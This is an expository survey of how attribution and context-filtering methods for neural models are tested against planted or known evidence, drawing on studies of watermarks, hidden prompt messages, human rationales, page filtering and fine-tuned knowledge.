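A model may ignore an informative feature added to the data and use something else. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, therefore weakened all the other clues first. In a task with two classes, they kept each example's label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. The expected accuracy of a classifier that uses only the original content is then at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the labels are random. They then altered part of the input to match the new label, for example by adding a watermark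 to every image in the positive class. Any model with near-perfect accuracy must have learned to use the watermark.

The absence of a feature can also be evidence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can classify them all by checking only the top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted both places as correct for every image. Their measure is the share of the total score that falls on the set F of features they might have altered:

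$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Here sᵢ is the attribution score of feature i. For a near-perfect model trained on random labels, the share should be close to 1.

Researchers trained 100 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, with labels assigned at random so that only alterations such as blurring or a watermark could predict them. About 70 of the classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy, which is practically impossible by luck with 200 test images. None of the five attribution methods consistently gave the altered region nearly all of the score. The best method, SHAP, averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features. It gave 69% of the score to altered regions that covered 40% of the image on average. The methods often detected a watermark better when the evidence was its presence rather than its absence.

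In a test on text, beer reviews were given random labels, and every article ("a", "an" or "the") was changed to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. This is strong evidence against treating attention as a score for individual words, but the attention layer may still have used the articles, since attention to "beer" may partly pick up the "the" before it.

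Zhou and colleagues used the same reviews to test filtering directly. They trained select-then-predict models of the REINFORCE and HardKuma types to keep between 7% and 15% of the words. Most of the models selected the articles almost perfectly. One HardKuma-type model instead tended to keep the first few words of each review, along with some articles, but its accuracy was also above 97%.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were uninformative. The REINFORCE models in particular kept some of the useless articles and missed some of the useful ones. Their accuracy was still above 97%, probably because every useful article in a review gives the same information, so one is enough. Comparing the selections with the planted evidence therefore distinguished good ones from bad ones, which accuracy could not do.

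### A message hidden in a long prompt

For large language models, researchers can plant the evidence in the prompt without training anything. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues took a long, unrelated text and hid in it a sentence giving the password to an invented place, "the zone of Hagazin". They ended the prompt by asking for the password, and scored the tokens only after confirming that the model had answered correctly. Their hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt (the general instructions at the start), the hidden message and the final question.

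Another test used the methods as filters on 2WikiMQA questions, deleting the lowest-scoring tokens first. The table shows hit ratios for Mistral 7B and accuracy after filtering for Qwen3 14B, all in percent. In the first row, every token has the same score.

| Scores used | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Accuracy, 50% deleted | Accuracy, 90% deleted | Accuracy, 95% deleted |
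|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2 | 0.7 | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 1.2 | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 |
| AtMan | 20.2 | 3.1 | 80.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 5.6 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Attention bias optimization | 45.3 | 15.4 | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

The paper's own method, attention bias optimization, searches for the smallest boosts to the model's attention that make the answer more likely. A token's score is the boost it receives. This measures how much extra attention to the token would help, which is not quite the same as how much the token contributed to the original answer. The method has by far the highest hit ratio and is the best filter at small budgets, but in the longest prompts about 85% of its score falls on irrelevant text.

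When the filter deletes half the tokens, the gradient norm's accuracy is only two points below the best method's, although its hit ratio is barely higher than if every token had the same score. The accuracy gap grows to 41 points when the filter deletes 95% of the tokens. The filtering and hit-ratio tests used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but accuracy when the filter keeps half the tokens would have been almost no help in judging the quality of the scores.

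A method with a low hit ratio can still be a good filter. In a 10,000-token prompt where each of the 72 relevant tokens scored 8 and every other token scored 1, the hit ratio would be only 5.5%, about the same as AT2's, because so many small scores add up. But a filter that kept the top 72 tokens would keep exactly the right ones. In practice, the errors do more harm, because Zhang and colleagues found that the methods gave high scores to common words such as "the" and to sentence breaks, which would take up part of a small token budget.

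A high hit ratio can also be misleading. A method that put its entire score on the final question would have a perfect hit ratio, but a filter based on its scores could drop the hidden message. Reporting the message's score separately would solve this.

### Evidence marked by people

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) uses a different kind of known evidence, human annotations, to filter texts from six datasets. It compares three versions of RoBERTa: one trained and tested on full texts, one trained on full texts but tested on only the words annotators marked, and one trained and tested on only those words. The second version shows how filtering affects a frozen model, and the third shows how well a model can do when it has been trained on filtered text.

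In four of the six datasets, at least one of the models tested on marked words beat the full-text model. The annotations worked well for MultiRC, the fact-checking dataset FEVER and long movie reviews. They worked poorly for SST and for WikiAttack, where the model checks Wikipedia comments for personal attacks. On e-SNLI, the inference dataset, the frozen model became much less accurate, but training on the marked words raised accuracy above the full-text level.

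Text length may explain much of this pattern. The texts in the three successful datasets average between 321 and 774 words, compared with 19 to 52 in the others. A long document has more irrelevant material to remove, while a 20-word sentence may become hard to interpret after losing two thirds of its words. Six datasets are too few to be sure, and they also differ in other ways.

The gain from training on e-SNLI may also involve label leakage. Annotators marked close to 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but only 16% when the two were unrelated. A model trained on these selections could learn that a very short rationale usually means "neutral", whatever words it contains. Carton and colleagues think this difference in length probably contributes to the dataset's unusual results. The frozen model could not learn this pattern, which may be one reason it did worse.

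People also leave out words that a model needs. To verify that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997, one annotator marked a sentence saying that "it" was released that year, but not the previous sentence, which contained the album's title. The filter therefore removed the words that connected the fact to the claim. When RoBERTa received only the marked text and the claim, the probability of its original answer fell almost to zero.

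On MultiRC, filtering lowered the average probability of the frozen model's original answers by about 0.15 but raised the model's accuracy. On SST, the probability fell by nearly the same amount, and accuracy also fell.

Carton and colleagues saw the gains as a sign that training models to select the same words as people could improve accuracy. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) later reported that imitating the annotations as closely as possible was not always the best way to improve it. The paper's more selective training methods raised accuracy on MultiRC by 3%.

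### Keeping only the correct pages or document

Filtering whole pages avoids broken sentences. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, which average about 41 pages. The models receive images of the pages, and another model grades their answers. In one experiment, four models answered questions about a single document, first from the whole document and then from only the pages that contain the evidence. In another, they answered from several documents or from only the one with the evidence. The table shows the average grade out of 100.

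| Model | Whole document | Correct pages only | Several documents | Correct document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.3 | 84.6 | 73.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 75.3 | 79.9 | 67.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.2 | 75.2 | 58.4 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0 | 71.1 | 53.3 | 66.7 |

The models did better with the smaller context in all eight comparisons, and removing irrelevant documents helped more than removing irrelevant pages. As with AT2's comparison on HotpotQA, the gain is an estimate of how much an ideal filter could help, but it doesn't show which pages a model used when it had the whole document. These models are fairly small, and stronger ones may gain less.

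The benchmark also asks models to cite the region of the page that supports each answer, and these citations are often inadequate. GPT-5.4 had the highest average grade of the 20 models tested, at 87.1, but it gave a correct answer with adequate supporting evidence on only 59.0% of questions. The citations are also self-reported, so a model might use the right table and then cite the wrong one.

### When two sentences state the same fact

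Known evidence also shows what goes wrong when a text repeats itself. Take this made-up notice:

*The Marlow clinic is closed on Thursdays. Parking is free for patients. There are no appointments on Thursdays because the clinic is shut. The pharmacy sells bandages.*

A model asked which weekday the clinic is closed answers "Thursday" with probability 0.98. The drops in the first four rows are the leave-one-out scores.

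| What is removed | Probability of "Thursday" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic is closed on Thursdays | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Parking is free | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| No appointments on Thursdays | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| The pharmacy sells bandages | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Both sentences about Thursdays | 0.15 | 0.83 |

Each of the two sentences about Thursdays scores almost zero because, when it is deleted, the other still supplies the answer. The irrelevant sentences score slightly higher because almost any deletion changes the probabilities a little. A filter that keeps the two highest-scoring sentences therefore keeps the ones about parking and bandages, and the probability of the right answer falls to 0.15.

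Each score in the table is correct, because removing either sentence about Thursdays on its own has almost no effect. But it would be a mistake to assume that removing both would also have almost no effect.

Recalculating the scores after each deletion, as Recursive ROAR does, prevents the failure. Once one sentence about Thursdays is gone, the other scores 0.82 and the filter keeps it. Deleting at random, as ContextCite does, also helps when there are only two copies, because this sometimes removes both, and the linear fit gives each about half of their joint effect.

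### When the model already knows the fact

A model's weights can also store the evidence, and filtering the input cannot remove it from the weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by scoring the context before and after teaching models some of the facts.

They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each came with six passages, three from a collection on which they later fine-tuned the models and three from a collection they kept out of the fine-tuning. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. They tested ContextCite and three other attribution methods:

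- **AttriBoT** approximates leave-one-out scores at lower cost.
- **TracLLM** repeatedly splits the context in half and continues with the highest-scoring parts.
- **TokenShapley** compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context, without deleting text.

Before fine-tuning, each model answered the questions under four conditions: with no context, with the full context, with the k highest-scoring passages removed, and with only those k passages. Trinh and colleagues combined the four accuracies into two ratios:

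$$\text{utility} = \frac{A_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - A_{\text{no context}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{no context}}}$$

$$\text{removal impact} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{top-}k\text{ removed}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{no context}}}$$

A is accuracy, and the denominator is the accuracy gained from the full context. Utility is the share of that gain that the top passages provide alone, and removal impact is the share lost when they are removed. For example, if accuracy is 50% with no context, 70% with the full context, 66% with only the top passages and 60% with those passages removed, utility is 0.8 and removal impact is 0.5. These ratios resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they score the model against the correct answers instead of its original ones.

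The next table gives utility and then removal impact with k = 3, so that the filter keeps half of the passages.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.35 | 0.78, 0.19 |
| TokenShapley | 0.30, 0.06 | 0.72, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.24 |
| AttriBoT | 0.50, 0.38 | 0.53, 0.33 | 0.78, 0.24 |
| TracLLM | 0.75, 0.38 | 0.86, 0.49 | 1.00, 0.44 |

With Qwen3 32B, TracLLM's top three passages alone provide the entire gain from the context, but removing them loses less than half of it, so the other three must provide much of the same help. All six passages were chosen for their relevance to the question and its correct answer. Three of them picked at random might therefore also have scored well, but the study doesn't report a random baseline.

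Both ratios are unreliable if the gain from the full context is small. If the context raises accuracy by one percentage point, an error of half a point in one of the other accuracies changes a ratio by 0.5. Trinh and colleagues don't report the gain or the accuracy with the full context, but their results for Llama suggest that the gain may be small. For ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, all 18 ratios across the three values of k match multiples of one eighth, after rounding.

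This pattern would appear if the full context had helped Llama answer only eight more questions correctly, a gain of 0.4 percentage points on the full set. The gain would be larger if the ratios were calculated from a small sample or from rounded accuracies. TokenShapley's ratios don't fit the pattern, although the denominator should be the same for all four methods. Small differences between methods on Llama mean little until the underlying accuracies are available.

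Fine-tuning raised accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B. A filter that deleted the whole context would therefore still leave Qwen3 8B with almost perfect accuracy.

The methods also ranked the passages differently after fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues compared each method's rankings before and after, using a measure that gives the most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. Scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so the lowest scores are close to chance.

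They conclude that the methods are unfaithful, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model also knows the fact. That expectation is right if the scores are meant to identify supporting evidence. But if they are meant to measure how much the model relied on the passage, the score should fall once the model knows the fact, and a change in the ranking may be faithful.

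The change in rankings may also have other causes. A model that learns the material may change its answer, and its new scores then explain the new answer. Passages with nearly equal scores can also swap places after any small change to the model. The study has no control model fine-tuned on unrelated text, which would have shown how much agreement to expect without the new knowledge.

The shift in the scores themselves better fits the explanation based on knowledge. After fine-tuning, scores tended to fall for the three methods that measure changes in the probability of the response, but hardly changed for TokenShapley.

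### Three reasons for a low score

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to identify where a fact came from. They adapted each method to label low-scoring passages as already known to the fine-tuned model and high-scoring ones as new information from the context. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a low score did not indicate that the model knew a passage's content.

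There are at least three reasons why a passage may have a low score, and a filter treats them all in the same way.

| Reason for the low score | Effect of deleting the passage | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| It is irrelevant | Little or none | The answer survives its removal alone and together with other passages |
| Another passage repeats it | None until the last copy goes | Remove similar passages together |
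| The model knows the fact | Little or none on accuracy, but the source is gone | Ask the question without any context |

The third case can look like a success because accuracy doesn't drop and the prompt gets shorter. Trinh and colleagues give the example of software documentation that says a command works in version 1 of a program. If the model already learned this in training, the passage may get a low score, and a filter may delete the sentence that a user needs to check the answer. Deleting such a passage is also riskier if what the model learned is less reliable than the document, since the model may answer correctly on a test set and still be wrong about a case it learned poorly.

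When building their benchmark, Ma and colleagues discarded questions that a large model could answer without any document. They also masked one piece of evidence at a time and dropped every question for which no single piece was essential, as happens when a fact is stated twice. These exclusions make the labels more reliable. But a filter that works on such a benchmark may do worse on ordinary documents, which often repeat themselves and contain facts that models already know.
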